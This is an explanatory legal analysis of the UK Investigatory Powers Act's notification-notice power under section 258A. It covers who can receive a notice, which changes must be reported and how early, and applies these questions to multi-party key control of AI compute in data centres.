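# The UK duty to give advance notice of security changes, and whether it could stop multi-party key control of AI compute

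## The law on lawful access and where the duty to give advance notice came from

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is the main UK statute on when the police, the intelligence services and other public authorities may obtain people's communications and data about those communications. Since 20 June 2025, section 258A has let the Home Secretary order a telecommunications operator to give warning before it makes technical changes that would affect its ability to help with warrants. Officials call such an order a notification notice. The term "telecommunications operator" includes email, messaging and cloud services as well as phone companies.

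The power may also apply to AI chips. Under a proposal called multi-party key control, the chips in a data centre would run very large jobs only after a set number of independent keyholders had agreed. A UK operator that installed this control might change what it can hand over to investigators, and so might have to tell the Home Secretary first. Parliament wrote the relevant law with phone networks and internet services in mind, and that law determines whether the operator would have to give notice and whether the state could then block the installation.

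### Warrants, authorisations and notices

Lawful access means the state's ability to get communications or data from an operator by legal order. The Act provides for it in two stages.

Warrants and authorisations are demands for data. Investigators need an interception warrant to read messages or listen to calls, an equipment interference warrant to take data from a phone or computer by interfering with the device, and an authorisation to get communications data (the who, when, where and how of a message, without its content). According to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a Secretary of State and a judge must both approve an interception warrant, while a police force's equipment interference warrant needs approval from its chief constable and a judge.

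A warrant can require an operator to take only those steps that are reasonably practicable, and what is practicable depends on how the operator has built its service. This is a large weakness from the state's point of view, because a warrant does not enable a company to read its customers' messages if the company has no means of doing so.

Notices deal with that problem. They are standing orders that the Home Secretary gives an operator before any particular demand, so that the operator can respond when a demand arrives. (The statutory term is "the Secretary of State", but the Home Office runs the regime.) Even with a notice in place, investigators need a warrant or authorisation before they can see any data.

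There are now four kinds of notice, and the *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) covers all of them. This statutory guidance is known as the Notices Code.

A retention notice under section 87 requires an operator to keep specified communications data for up to 12 months. Without a notice, an operator does not have to retain anything under the Act.

A technical capability notice, under section 253, requires an operator to keep the ability to give specified kinds of help with warrants. That can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator, or someone acting for it, has applied. The Home Secretary can impose only obligations that appear in regulations approved by Parliament. In practice, only operators that receive demands repeatedly are likely to be given these notices.

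A national security notice under section 252 requires an operator in the UK to take whatever steps the notice specifies in the interests of national security. The guidance gives modest examples, such as sending a communication by a particular route or keeping a pool of trusted staff. The Home Secretary cannot give a notice whose main purpose is to do something for which the law requires a warrant or authorisation.

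A notification notice under section 258A requires an operator to tell the Home Secretary about specified changes before making them. The notice alone gives no power to forbid or delay those changes.

### Approval by a Judicial Commissioner

Before the Home Secretary can give a retention, technical capability or national security notice, a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision. Judicial Commissioners must hold or have held high judicial office. In November 2023, 17 of them supported the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the whole system. Ministers call this double approval the "double lock". *Implementation of the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (Jarvis, 2025) describes the same process for the most intrusive warrants.

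The Commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on whether the notice is necessary and whether its requirements are proportionate to its aim, rather than taking the decision afresh. The Commissioner must apply the principles a court would use in judicial review, the procedure for testing whether a government decision is lawful. Under the Notices Code, the review must also be careful enough to satisfy the Act's general duties on privacy. If the Commissioner refuses to approve the notice, the Home Secretary can drop it or refer it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose refusal is final.

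Notification notices are the exception because no judge has to approve them. Before giving one under section 258A, added by the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the Home Secretary must consult the operator, weigh factors such as cost and likely benefit, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

### The older duty to warn

At least some operators were under a duty to give the Home Office advance notice of changes well before 2025. That duty comes from the *Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, which list what a technical capability notice may contain. The duty appears in nearly identical words in paragraph 13 of Schedule 1 for interception, paragraph 13 of Schedule 2 for communications data and paragraph 11 of Schedule 3 for equipment interference.

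An operator under that duty must set up arrangements, agreed with the Home Secretary, for giving warning "within a reasonable time" of

- proposed changes to the services or systems to which its notice relates,
- proposed changes to existing services or systems, where they fit a description in the notice, and
- the development of new services or systems.

The last item, on its face, covers any new telecommunications service the operator develops, even one that would not make a warrant harder to carry out. This is wider than the stated purpose of the whole duty, which is to maintain the capability to help with warrants.

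Operators with a retention notice have a parallel duty. Under the Notices Code, they must report new services and changes to the services their notice covers as early as is practical and before launch. This is so that the Home Secretary can consider whether to extend the notice to the new or changed services.

It is less clear how many technical capability notices contain the duty. According to paragraph 13.21 of the guidance, the duty binds everyone who holds such a notice. According to the next two paragraphs, a notice may include the duty only if the Home Secretary and a Judicial Commissioner both consider it necessary and proportionate. The narrower reading is probably right, because the 2018 Regulations list possible obligations and each notice specifies which of them apply to its recipient.

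When it proposed the new power, the Home Office (2023) acknowledged in *Government response to the Home Office consultation on revised notices regimes* that the Act "already provides for a notification requirement", and cited the three paragraphs of the 2018 Regulations in a footnote. It wrote that it aimed to "isolate" that requirement and so formalise what it expected of operators.

### The operators that owed no warning

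The older duty had a gap because it applied only to operators that held a technical capability notice. An operator can receive a warrant without holding one, and many companies can answer warrants with the systems they already run for their own business. Such a company, if it held no notice, could change those systems without telling anyone.

Suppose a messaging company stores its users' messages in readable form and answers a few dozen warrants a year. It decides to move to end-to-end encryption, after which only the sender and recipient can read a message. If a technical capability notice required the company to warn of such changes, the Home Office would learn of the plan before the company carried it out. Without such a notice, the Home Office might first learn of the change from a press release, or when a warrant produced no readable messages.

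According to paragraph 14.3 of the Notices Code, the reason for the new power is that operators may have to disclose data under a warrant although they are "not subject to an existing notice", and the Home Secretary may need to assess changes that would affect their ability to do so. Paragraph 14.5 adds that an operator that already has to report changes under a technical capability or national security notice is unlikely to need a notification notice as well. This describes expected practice, since nothing in section 258A prevents the Home Secretary from giving both.

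The Home Office's Explanatory Notes describe the gap most bluntly, but they are slightly misleading. An operator has no duty under section 258A until the Home Secretary has given it a notification notice, and the Home Secretary can give one only to an operator that helps, or has helped, with warrants, authorisations or notices under the Act. Paragraph 113 of the Notes describes the 2024 Act as imposing obligations on operators that have not yet received a notice, which, read literally, would require every such operator to report.

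Nobody outside government can say how large the gap was, because the Home Office does not publish the names of operators that hold notices, and an operator may not reveal that it holds one without permission. The best public evidence is the government's forecast in its 2023 response that the new duty would apply to a "relatively small number of companies", those that routinely provide lawful access.

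### From the 2023 consultation to June 2025

Powers of this general kind go back to section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. The 2016 Act replaced them with the three older notices, but by 2023 the Home Office thought those were losing their effect. On 5 June that year it opened an eight-week consultation. The accompanying ministerial statement, the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016: Consultation on notices regimes* (2023), explained that changes in technology and the growing amount of data operators held overseas risked weakening the capabilities of the police and intelligence agencies.

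The consultation had five objectives. The government wanted to

- stop operators from making changes that would harm lawful access while they challenged a notice,
- oblige operators to take part in consultations about proposed notices,
- make the rules fit companies with complex international structures, perhaps with stronger enforcement,
- create the separate duty to give advance notice, and
- require renewal of each notice after two years.

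It later dropped the obligation to take part in consultations, along with the idea of fines.

Of the 301 responses, 289 came from members of the public, most of them through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The Open Rights Group's *Response to Consultation on revised notices regimes in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* described the proposals as "squarely aimed" at making companies less likely to introduce encryption. The Home Office replied that none of the five objectives specifically concerned end-to-end encryption, which is true of their wording. But the Explanatory Notes to the eventual Act describe the notice changes as a way to help the UK prepare for multinational companies "rolling out technology that precludes lawful access", and end-to-end encryption is the obvious example. The campaigners seem to have been right about the motive.

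Advance notice drew more direct comment than any other objective. The main fear was that it would give the Home Office a veto over new products, which the government denied. Some respondents also objected that an operator cannot always know which engineering changes might affect lawful access. One suggested that the duty might be workable if each notice described the specific capabilities it covered. The final design is close to that suggestion. Each notification notice has a confidential annex, drawn up after consultation with the operator, that identifies the services and systems the notice covers.

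The government published its response on 7 November 2023 and introduced the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill in the House of Lords the next day. In its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, objected to the pace. It said that the review had surprised many companies, that the consultation had been very high-level, and that there had been no further formal consultation on specific proposals. The dates support the last point, since one day left no time to comment on the response before the Bill appeared. The Bill reached the Commons on 31 January 2024 and received Royal Assent on 25 April, five and a half months after its introduction. The sentence that creates the power was unchanged, since the text techUK quoted from clause 20 of the Bill matches the opening of section 258A word for word.

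The power did not come into force at Royal Assent. Section 21 of the 2024 Act, which inserts section 258A, limits the duty to the kinds of change specified in regulations, and no such regulations existed yet. Most of the rest of the Act took effect on 14 October 2024, the same day the Home Office opened a 12-week consultation on draft regulations and eight draft codes of practice.

This consultation closed on 6 January 2025 with 19 responses. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: Response to consultation* (2025) lists the respondents as two technology companies, three trade associations, three think tanks, three public authorities, four interest groups and charities, one other body and three members of the public. Several complained that "relevant change" and "reasonable time", the terms that determine what an operator must report and when, were too vague. The Home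 Office replied that it had deliberately kept both terms broad because the companies involved differ so much.

It also denied that notification notices would hold back innovation, arguing that they were not a "novel or significant change" to a regime that had run for decades without demonstrable harm. The duty to warn was indeed old, but the new power extends it to companies that had never been under it, which weakens the argument. While the identities of the companies concerned remain secret, outsiders also cannot check the claim that the regime did no demonstrable harm.

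Dan Jarvis, the security minister, laid the revised drafts before Parliament on 31 March 2025. Both Houses had to approve them. The final regulations, *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025), define a relevant change, in essence, as one that materially affects the operator's capability to help under the Act. The Home Office produced no full impact assessment because it foresaw no significant effect on business. According to Digital Policy Alert (2025), a database of technology regulation, ministers adopted the regulations on 5 June and they took effect the next day. The Notices Code came into force with them.

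Section 21 came into force on 20 June 2025 under a separate commencement order, so no notification notice can have been given before that date. The definition and the guidance, which were written for the power in section 21, had come into force two weeks earlier.

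## Who can be given a notification notice

The Home Secretary can give a notification notice only to a "relevant operator". Leaving postal companies aside, this means a body that is, or plans to become, a telecommunications operator and has already helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. Nearly all businesses with a computer network meet the first condition, but many cannot be given a notice because they have never provided such help. These probably include some of the bodies that would take part in multi-party key control.

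### What makes someone a telecommunications operator

Under section 261(10) of the Investigatory Powers Act, a telecommunications operator is a person (which includes a company) who does any of the following:

- offers or provides a telecommunications service to persons in the UK
- controls or provides a telecommunication system that is wholly or partly in the UK, or controlled from the UK
- controls or provides a telecommunication system that is neither in the UK nor controlled from it, but that another person uses to offer or provide a telecommunications service to persons in the UK.

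Section 19 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added the part of the definition of an operator that covers overseas systems. It took effect on 14 October 2024. For example, one company in a group might sign up British customers while another, in Ireland, runs the servers. The Irish company has no system in the UK and may offer nothing to anyone there, so before the change it could fairly argue that it was not an operator. It is one now, because the other company uses the Irish company's system to serve people in the UK.

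Everything then depends on the words "system", "service" and "communication", and Parliament defined all of them broadly.

A telecommunication system is a system, including its apparatus, that exists to facilitate the transmission of communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy. A communication can be speech, music, pictures, "data of any description", or a signal that passes between two machines to operate or control one of them. An instruction telling a chip to start a job is therefore a communication. A telecommunications service gives people access to a system and the means of using it, whoever provides the system. Subsection (12) adds services that help to create, manage or store communications that pass, or may pass, over a system.

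A telecommunications operator's system need not serve the public, and carrying messages need not be its main purpose. The Act's definition of a postal service does have a main-purpose test, so leaving one out here looks deliberate. Read literally, the definition of a telecommunications operator covers an accountancy firm with an office network in Leeds, because the firm controls a telecommunication system in the UK.

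The Home Office reads the definitions almost as widely. Its guidance, the Notices Code, describes them as intentionally broad so that they stay relevant to new technologies. Paragraph 2.4 includes web-based email, messaging applications and cloud services, and paragraph 2.6 adds hotels, airport lounges and public transport that give customers access to communications. Paragraph 2.23 even treats a car hire company as providing a telecommunications service when a driver types a name and address into its online booking form.

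There are two limits. Paragraph 2.2 requires a connection with the UK. Under paragraph 2.5, the providers of websites and applications are operators "only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service". An online marketplace may be an operator because it connects users to its site or lets buyers and sellers exchange messages, but this does not bring its warehouses within the Act. Section 258A(3) similarly limits a notification notice to changes to the operator's own telecommunications services and to telecommunication systems that it controls or provides. A company that is an operator for only one part of its business therefore cannot be given a notice covering the rest.

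A court may take the guidance into account but would decide for itself what the Act means, and it might well not accept that the booking form is covered. It would have much less reason to doubt that cloud services are covered, because subsection (12) expressly mentions storage.

### The need to have helped before

Under the narrower test, in section 258A(11) and (12), the operator or would-be operator must be one that "provides (or has provided) assistance in relation to any warrant, authorisation or notice" under the Act. The wording sets no minimum amount of assistance and no time limit, so one small disclosure made long ago is enough.

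Oddly, the condition also applies to people who are only proposing to become operators. Most start-ups would not meet it, because they have no history of helping investigators, but some prospective operators would. A firm can have helped without being an operator, since section 41 lets investigators serve an interception warrant on anyone they think may be able to help, and officers with an authorisation for communications data can ask anyone they believe holds the data to disclose it. A company that closed one messaging service and plans another would also qualify.

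An operator does not satisfy subsection (12) merely because it is expected to help in future, and guidance cannot widen the statute. The Home Office's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024) nonetheless treats the duty as also covering operators that have not yet given lawful access but are expected to, if that access would have real operational value. Paragraph 14.4 of the Notices Code has similar wording, but goes on to set out the statutory condition correctly. The reference to operational value is therefore best read as an extra filter that the Home Office applies to operators that already qualify.

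TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2024) records that the security minister, Thomas Tugendhat, moved amendments in the Commons committee on 7 March 2024 so that the new sections would use the term "relevant operator" consistently. Under current law, the condition of past assistance applies to variations of a notice as well as to the original.

The Act does not fully define "assistance". For interception warrants, section 41(5) treats it as including any disclosure to the investigators of material obtained under the warrant. More generally, these responses should count:

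- carrying out an interception or equipment interference warrant, or helping investigators to do so
- disclosing account details or usage records under a communications data authorisation, whether the officer required them or merely asked
- doing what a retention, technical capability or national security notice requires.

Other help does not count, because it has no connection with a warrant, authorisation or notice under this Act. Examples are disclosure under a foreign court's order and a voluntary answer to an emergency request that no authorisation supports. The most important exclusion is help given under a production order, by which a judge requires someone to hand over material under other legislation. Section 6 expressly preserves court orders and other statutory powers as lawful ways to obtain stored communications.

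An AI company could therefore give the police hundreds of a suspect's saved conversations under production orders without becoming a relevant operator, while a company that had disclosed one customer's email address under a communications data authorisation would be a relevant operator.

It also limits what anyone can learn from transparency reports, in which technology companies publish counts of the government requests they receive. A single UK total may combine authorisations under this Act with production orders and emergency requests, so readers would need a breakdown by legal basis to tell whether a company meets the condition. A company that reports no UK requests has probably never met it, although secrecy rules may keep some warrants out of its count.

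It is unclear whether an operator has "provided assistance" if it searched its records, found nothing and told the police so. It probably has, since searching is work done for the investigators, but "assistance" could also mean only help that produced something. It is also unclear how the test applies to corporate groups. Subsection (12) refers to what "the operator or person" has done, and nothing in section 258A treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one. A newly formed subsidiary would therefore seem not to have provided assistance, even if its parent has answered warrants for years.

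### Five bodies in an AI key scheme

A cloud company that rents out accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is an operator on almost any reading of the definition, because its customers reach the chips over a network and store data on its machines. The cables and switches between the chips exist to move data, and the definition does not require that to be the system's main purpose. The company could reasonably argue that it sells calculation and that a cluster of accelerators does not exist to transmit anything, but that argument applies only to the chips themselves.

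Whether the Home Secretary could give a company a notice depends partly on whether it has ever disclosed anything under the Act. A large cloud company that also hosts email and file storage very probably has. A specialist that rents whole clusters to half a dozen AI laboratories may never have received a request, and even if it had, the exemption for companies serving fewer than 10,000 persons might apply. The operator in the example scheme (an invented UK data centre where three of five keyholders must approve large jobs) could be either kind of company.

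The provider of an AI assistant is a slightly harder case, but it is probably an operator. A user's question and the model's answer are both data sent over a network, and the provider usually stores them. Under the statute, communications can pass between a person and a thing, so the wording does not support exempting the provider because its assistant is a party to the conversation rather than a carrier of other people's messages. The Home Office's car hire example does not draw that distinction either. If the model ran entirely on the user's own laptop, the provider would have a much better case for not being an operator, at least for that product. A provider that is an operator becomes a relevant operator once it has answered an authorisation, for example by telling the police who holds an account.

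A notice would still not cover everything the provider does. If it trains its models in a separate data centre that belongs to another company, key control there would be a change to that company's system. The assistant provider would have to report the change only if it controlled that system or if the change affected a service it offered.

A chip maker is less likely to count as an operator, because selling apparatus for someone's network is different from providing or controlling the network. Issuing firmware, the built-in software that governs how a chip starts and runs, does not obviously change this. The maker may well be an operator for the website from which customers download the update, but installing the update changes the customer's system, so the customer would be the one with a change to report.

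The answer might be different if every chip needed an unlocking signal from the maker's server before running a large job. The maker would then be running a system that transmits signals to control apparatus, which is close to the statutory wording. If the server were abroad and a UK data centre relied on it to serve customers, the 2024 limb might apply. Even then, the maker could be given a notification notice only if it had previously helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice, and a company that only makes chips has little that investigators would ask for.

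A non-profit keyholder looks safe from a notification notice. It examines requests and sends approvals over a network, which makes it a user of that network rather than its operator. It may be an operator of its own office network, but a notice about that network would be useless to the Home Office. The keyholder is also very unlikely to have provided assistance before.

Section 258A(5) also requires the notice to be necessary to maintain the recipient's own capability to help. The Home Secretary therefore could not justify giving a notice to the keyholder on the ground that the keyholder's refusal to approve a job might leave the data centre unable to comply with a warrant. By contrast, since the change made by section 19 of the 2024 Act, the Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice to one operator to secure another operator's capability.

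The condition of past assistance matters most for a new consortium. Several companies might form a joint company to build a UK data centre, with key control installed from the first day. Before the data centre opens, the joint company is proposing to become an operator, so it satisfies section 258A(11). But it has never answered a warrant, so it fails subsection (12), and the Home Secretary cannot give it a notification notice. It could design, install and switch on the controls without notifying the Home Secretary.

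Once the consortium has answered its first authorisation, the Home Secretary could require it to give warning of later changes. A genuine request about one customer would be enough. The police could not lawfully make a request simply to bring the consortium within the power, because an authorisation must be necessary for a purpose such as preventing or detecting crime, and proportionate to that purpose. A notice would not apply retrospectively to key control that was already running.

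The government could get round this gap in two ways. If a founding member has answered warrants and itself controls the data centre's systems, the Home Secretary could give that member a notification notice. The government could also use a technical capability notice. The *Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* cover people proposing to become operators and do not require past assistance, though they exclude anyone who provides a telecommunications service only in connection with banking, insurance or similar business, an exception that section 258A lacks. A technical capability notice is the stronger power and would need a Judicial Commissioner's approval, but it is the only one of the two notices that could be given to a wholly new operator.

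### Enforcement by injunction

Section 258A(10) lets the Home Secretary bring civil proceedings to enforce the duty to give warning and the duty to keep the notice secret. In England and Wales the obvious remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or not do it. The Scottish equivalent is an order for specific performance of a statutory duty. A court can also grant "any other appropriate relief".

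Section 258A does not make it a crime to ignore the notice. By contrast, an operator that knowingly fails in its duty under an interception warrant faces up to two years in prison under section 43(7). But disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or imprisonment.

An injunction could delay the launch of key control as well as make the operator give notice. Section 258A(9) requires the operator to give notice "a reasonable time before" it makes the change. If the Home Office discovered that an operator was about to switch on key control without notice, it could ask the court to delay the launch until the operator had given notice and a reasonable time had passed. There is a good argument for such an order, because launching any sooner would breach section 258A(9).

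The order could not properly last any longer, because the notice gives no power to block the change. A court also seems unlikely to order an operator to remove key control it had already installed, when the operator could have installed it lawfully after giving proper warning. So the remedy is useful mainly if the Home Office learns of the change from another source before the operator makes it.

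### Operators outside the UK

Section 258A does not specify whether the Home Secretary can give a notice to an operator abroad, or whether a UK court can enforce it there. The omission stands out because other parts of the regime explicitly cover one or both points. The table draws on the Act and paragraphs 9.1, 10.5, 10.12 and 10.13 of the Notices Code.

| Order | Can it go to an operator abroad? | Can a UK court enforce it against an operator abroad? |
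|---|---|---|
| Interception warrant | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly |
| Notice to disclose communications data | Yes, expressly | No express rule |
| Retention notice | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly |
| Technical capability notice for interception or targeted communications data | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly |
| Technical capability notice for equipment interference | Yes, expressly | No |
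| National security notice | No | No |
| Notification notice | No express rule | No express rule |

The case against giving notification notices to persons outside the UK is that section 258A doesn't provide for it, whereas the Act does for technical capability notices. Section 253(8) lets the Home Secretary give technical capability notices to persons outside the UK and impose requirements on them there, and section 255 sets out how to deliver such a notice and when a court can enforce it abroad.

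Ministers and drafters had considered how notices would apply overseas. In January 2024 the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe (2024) confirmed in a letter to Lord Fox, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, that retention and technical capability notices already applied to persons and conduct outside the UK. According to techUK, the Bill extended overseas enforcement to retention notices. The review freeze bans harmful changes while an operator challenges a notice, and the Bill amended section 255(10) so that a court could enforce this freeze against some operators abroad. Parliament could therefore have added a line to section 258A if it wanted the same result there.

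UK courts also presume that a statute does not govern what foreign companies do abroad unless Parliament has made clear that it does. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in 2021, in a case brought by the American engineering company KBR. It held that the Serious Fraud Office's power to demand documents did not extend to documents held abroad by a foreign company with no UK presence.

There are good arguments the other way. The definition of a telecommunications operator expressly includes companies whose systems are entirely overseas, and section 258A adopts it without restriction. When Parliament wanted to confine a power to operators in the UK, it said so, as with national security notices. Section 258A(10) also lacks the limit in section 255(10), which allows certain notices to be enforced only against persons in the UK.

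The Home Office evidently assumes that it can give notification notices abroad. Paragraph 14.16 of the Notices Code requires the Home Secretary to work with operators outside the UK to avoid conflicts with foreign law. But the paragraph is poor evidence of what section 258A means. It refers to whether steps are "reasonably practicable" and whether the operator can "give effect to the warrant", although section 258A has no test of practicability and a notification notice involves no warrant. The wording closely resembles the Act's rules on interception warrants, and the Home Office seems to have carried it over without much thought. Like the Act, paragraph 14.19, on enforcement, doesn't say whether notification notices can be enforced abroad.

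The parliamentary debates do little to clarify who can be given a notice. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18*, a member of the Commons committee says that the Bill "is extraterritorial", but that clause concerned reviews of the older notices. Industry still feared that the Bill would have a wide reach. techUK argued in *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, published as the Bill entered the Commons, that the changes would make conflicts of law worse.

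The Home Secretary can probably give a notification notice to an overseas operator that serves people in the UK and has provided assistance before, because the breadth of the definition is hard to explain otherwise. Enforcement is more doubtful. A company with a British office and British assets would be unwise to rely on the omission in section 258A(10), since a court could easily take jurisdiction over it and penalise it for disobeying. Against a company with no British office or assets, the presumption would be a serious obstacle, and even if a claim succeeded, the resulting injunction might be unenforceable.

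The question would seldom decide the outcome for key control at a UK data centre, because whoever runs the site has buildings and chips in the country, and the system is in the UK whatever the owner's nationality. It does matter for a foreign company that supplies part of the control from abroad, such as a chip maker with an unlocking server in California.

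## Which changes must be notified, and how early

An operator with a notification notice must report a proposed change only if it concerns a service or system named in the notice and would materially affect the operator's capability to help with warrants, authorisations or notices. Small operators and software fixes are exempt. The operator must report the change "a reasonable time" before making it, but neither the law nor the guidance specifies a number of days.

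The example scheme could take three forms, called variants A, B and C, and this test gives different results for them. The operator probably has nothing to report if key control limits only which jobs the chips run, but it almost certainly has to report a change that takes away its ability to decrypt data on its own.

### The material-effect test

Section 258A leaves the definition of a relevant change to regulations. Under regulation 3 of the 2025 Regulations, a change is relevant if it would have "a material effect on the capability of the relevant operator" to give any help that a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act may require. The test concerns capability, so an operator with no current warrant must still report a change that would make it materially less able to comply with a future one.

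Regulation 3 lists four kinds of change that count, provided they have a material effect:

- a change to how long the operator keeps data
- a change in its ability to provide communications data lawfully
- a change in its ability to provide the content of communications lawfully
- the decommissioning of a service or system.

The list is not exhaustive. Under paragraph 14.7 of the Notices Code, the Home Secretary may specify further relevant changes in the notice itself, but section 258A(2) limits a notice to changes that fall within the regulations. The operator would therefore not have to report a change specified in the notice if it had no material effect on the operator's capability.

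The consultation draft, *Investigatory Powers (Notification Notices, Review Periods and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, used a different test. It referred to a "negative effect" but did not expressly limit its four listed changes to those that had one. An operator could have read it as a requirement to report every change to a retention period, even an increase.

Industry had asked for a higher threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2025) proposed limiting the duty to changes that "demonstrably and significantly impact" lawful access, and requiring evidence of that impact. CCIA, an international trade association for communications and technology firms, wanted minor changes excluded. The word "material" partly meets these requests, although the Home Office's response to the consultation gives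 no reason for the new wording.

The final test is wider than the draft in one respect, because a material effect can be an improvement. Read literally, regulation 3 covers an operator that doubles its retention period. The Home Office would struggle to justify requiring the operator to report this, since a notice must be necessary for "maintaining" the operator's capability. The wording matters more for changes that help investigators in one way and hinder them in another. Under the draft, the operator could have argued that the overall effect of such a change was not negative.

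The older wording still applies to the review freeze, which bans harmful changes while an operator challenges certain other notices. A freeze could therefore forbid a change that reduces capability too slightly to require reporting under a notification notice.

The explanatory note to the final Regulations describes a relevant change as one with a material effect on "existing" lawful access capabilities. The word "existing" does not appear in regulation 3, and the note is not part of the law, but a court could use the note to interpret the regulation. If it did, an operator would not have to report a change that only stopped it from gaining a capability it had never had.

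Regulation 3 also names five matters that bear on whether an effect is material:

- the current or expected number of warrants, authorisations or requests
- the operational importance of the data the operator provides in response
- the types of service it provides
- its customer base
- its market share.

All five describe the operator rather than the change. The Home Office's 2024 *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* presented them as criteria for choosing which operators should get a notice. They are now part of the definition, so the same engineering work can be a relevant change at a company that answers thousands of requests a year but not at one that answers two. They are also awkward to apply, because the operator has to decide whether to report but only the investigators know how useful its data has been.

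Parliament did not refine the test. In the Lords debate of 12 May 2025, the Conservative peer Lord Davies of Gower called it "a key test" and raised respondents' concerns about the definition. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the government had taken the companies' points into account, but said no more about the definition.

### Services and systems named in the notice

The duty covers only the services and systems listed in the notice's confidential annex. If the annex names a cloud company's email service but not its AI cluster, the company can put the cluster under key control without telling anyone. According to paragraph 14.8 of the Notices Code, the annex also includes any special technical capabilities known only to the operator and the Home Secretary.

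The notification duty is weak for new systems. Under paragraph 14.25, the Home Secretary may vary a notice when an operator introduces a service or system that the current notice does not cover. This implies that the operator has no duty to report changes to the new system until the Home Secretary varies the notice. The older duty under a technical capability notice is stronger here because it can extend to the development of new services.

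Suppose an operator's notice names one data centre, and the operator builds a second with key control in place from opening day. It may have nothing to report if it leaves the first data centre alone, but it probably does if it moves customers from the first to the second, since the guidance includes the introduction of a new system "that would impact existing capabilities". The Home Office could cover more of these cases by describing systems in the annex by type, such as all the operator's accelerator clusters in the UK, which section 258A does not forbid.

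### The Home Office's examples

Paragraph 14.11 of the Notices Code gives five examples, all of which assume that the notice names the service or system in question.

| Change | When the Home Office expects to hear |
|---|---|
| The operator cuts its retention period from six months to five | A reasonable time before the change |
| The operator cuts its retention period from six months to seven days | Earlier than for the one-month cut, because the effect could be much greater |
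| The operator decommissions a service | A reasonable time before closure, so that investigators can carry out further warrants |
| Another company acquires the operator, which affects its capabilities | As soon as reasonably practicable, because takeovers can be commercially sensitive |
| The operator makes a major update to its network | Early, to leave the most time for an assessment |

The one-month cut is hard to reconcile with the final Regulations. Investigators would lose only records between five and six months old, and the guidance classes the cut as a relevant change without addressing whether that loss is material. The example probably dates from the draft regulations, which listed any change to a retention period, without qualification. Paragraph 14.6 still cites the draft's title and numbering. The Regulations prevail over the guidance, so an operator that seldom receives requests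 for old records could reasonably treat the cut as immaterial, though reporting it would be safer.

CCIA warned that AI services process and then delete so much data that retention periods could materially affect their costs. A company that wanted to delete users' conversations sooner to save on storage might have to report the plan.

A longer list in paragraph 14.10 includes new functionality, moving parts of a network offshore, changes in procedures for "tasking and support", and changes in the operator's ability to meet agreed response times. CCIA objected that "new functionality" was potentially extremely broad and should cover only features that might harm lawful access. The material-effect test already largely imposes that limit, because guidance cannot make a harmless feature a relevant change. The item on response times matters more for key control, since getting approval from three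 outside bodies takes time even if they always agree.

### Small operators and defect fixes

A change is not relevant if the operator making it "does not provide, and does not intend to provide" telecommunications services to more than 10,000 persons. The Home Office took this threshold from the 2018 Regulations on technical capability notices, but the new exemption is broader. The 2018 threshold exempts small operators from obligations about interception and equipment interference, but not from those about communications data. A small operator may therefore have to warn of changes under a technical capability notice for communications data, but a notification notice could not require it to report anything.

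The guidance describes the exemption as covering operators that serve "fewer than 10,000" persons. The Regulations, which prevail over the guidance, also exempt an operator that serves exactly 10,000.

The exemption depends on the size of the whole operator, so a cloud company with a million email customers cannot claim it for a cluster that it rents to six AI laboratories. It also depends on the operator's intentions. The words "does not intend to provide" also appeared in an earlier set of draft regulations, and ISPreview, a website about UK internet providers, pointed out then that they are tricky for a growing business to interpret. A new company may aim for tens of thousands of customers years before it has them, and may never reach that number.

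The other exemption is for a change that both repairs a defect in installed software and does not alter what the software is meant to do. The Home Office took this test from the National Cyber Security Centre's definition of a security patch.

Adding encryption fails this test because it gives the software a new function, even if the operator's only motive is security (see also paragraph 14.12 of the Notices Code). But repairing a flaw in existing encryption is exempt because it restores what the software was meant to do. This holds even if investigators had been relying on the flaw.

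Encryption that falls outside the exemption is not automatically a relevant change. The guidance states only that it "might" be. An operator that encrypts the link between two of its own machines and keeps the keys can probably still hand over everything it could before.

Like added encryption, key control would fall outside the exemption because it would make the chips do something new, even if it arrived in a firmware update that the chip maker described as a security improvement. Once it was running, the operator could fix bugs in it without giving notice.

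### What counts as a reasonable time

The Home Office also took the phrase "reasonable time" from the 2018 Regulations, and has twice declined to define it, saying that the right period depends on the scale and timing of the change. The operator and the Home Office can use the consultation before the notice to agree on what to expect, and an operator would be wise to insist on this because it has little other guidance. CCIA proposed that the Technical Advisory Board, a statutory panel with members from industry and government, should advise when the two sides disagreed. The final guidance on reasonable time does not include this step.

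After an operator reports a change, officials assess its effects with the police and intelligence agencies, and the Home Secretary will contact the operator within ten working days if more information is needed. This is the only time limit in the guidance, and the assessment itself has no deadline. Hearing nothing within the ten days does not mean that the operator has approval, which it does not need, or that it gave notice early enough.

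A court would probably consider how much access was at stake and how long officials needed to assess the change and adapt. A few weeks' notice might be enough for a small cut in retention, but several months would be easier to defend for a change that closed off a heavily used service.

Urgent security work could justify a much shorter notice period. CCIA cited Salt Typhoon, a cyber-espionage operation, as evidence that operators must respond quickly to new threats. If an operator needed to encrypt a system during an attack, a day's notice might be reasonable.

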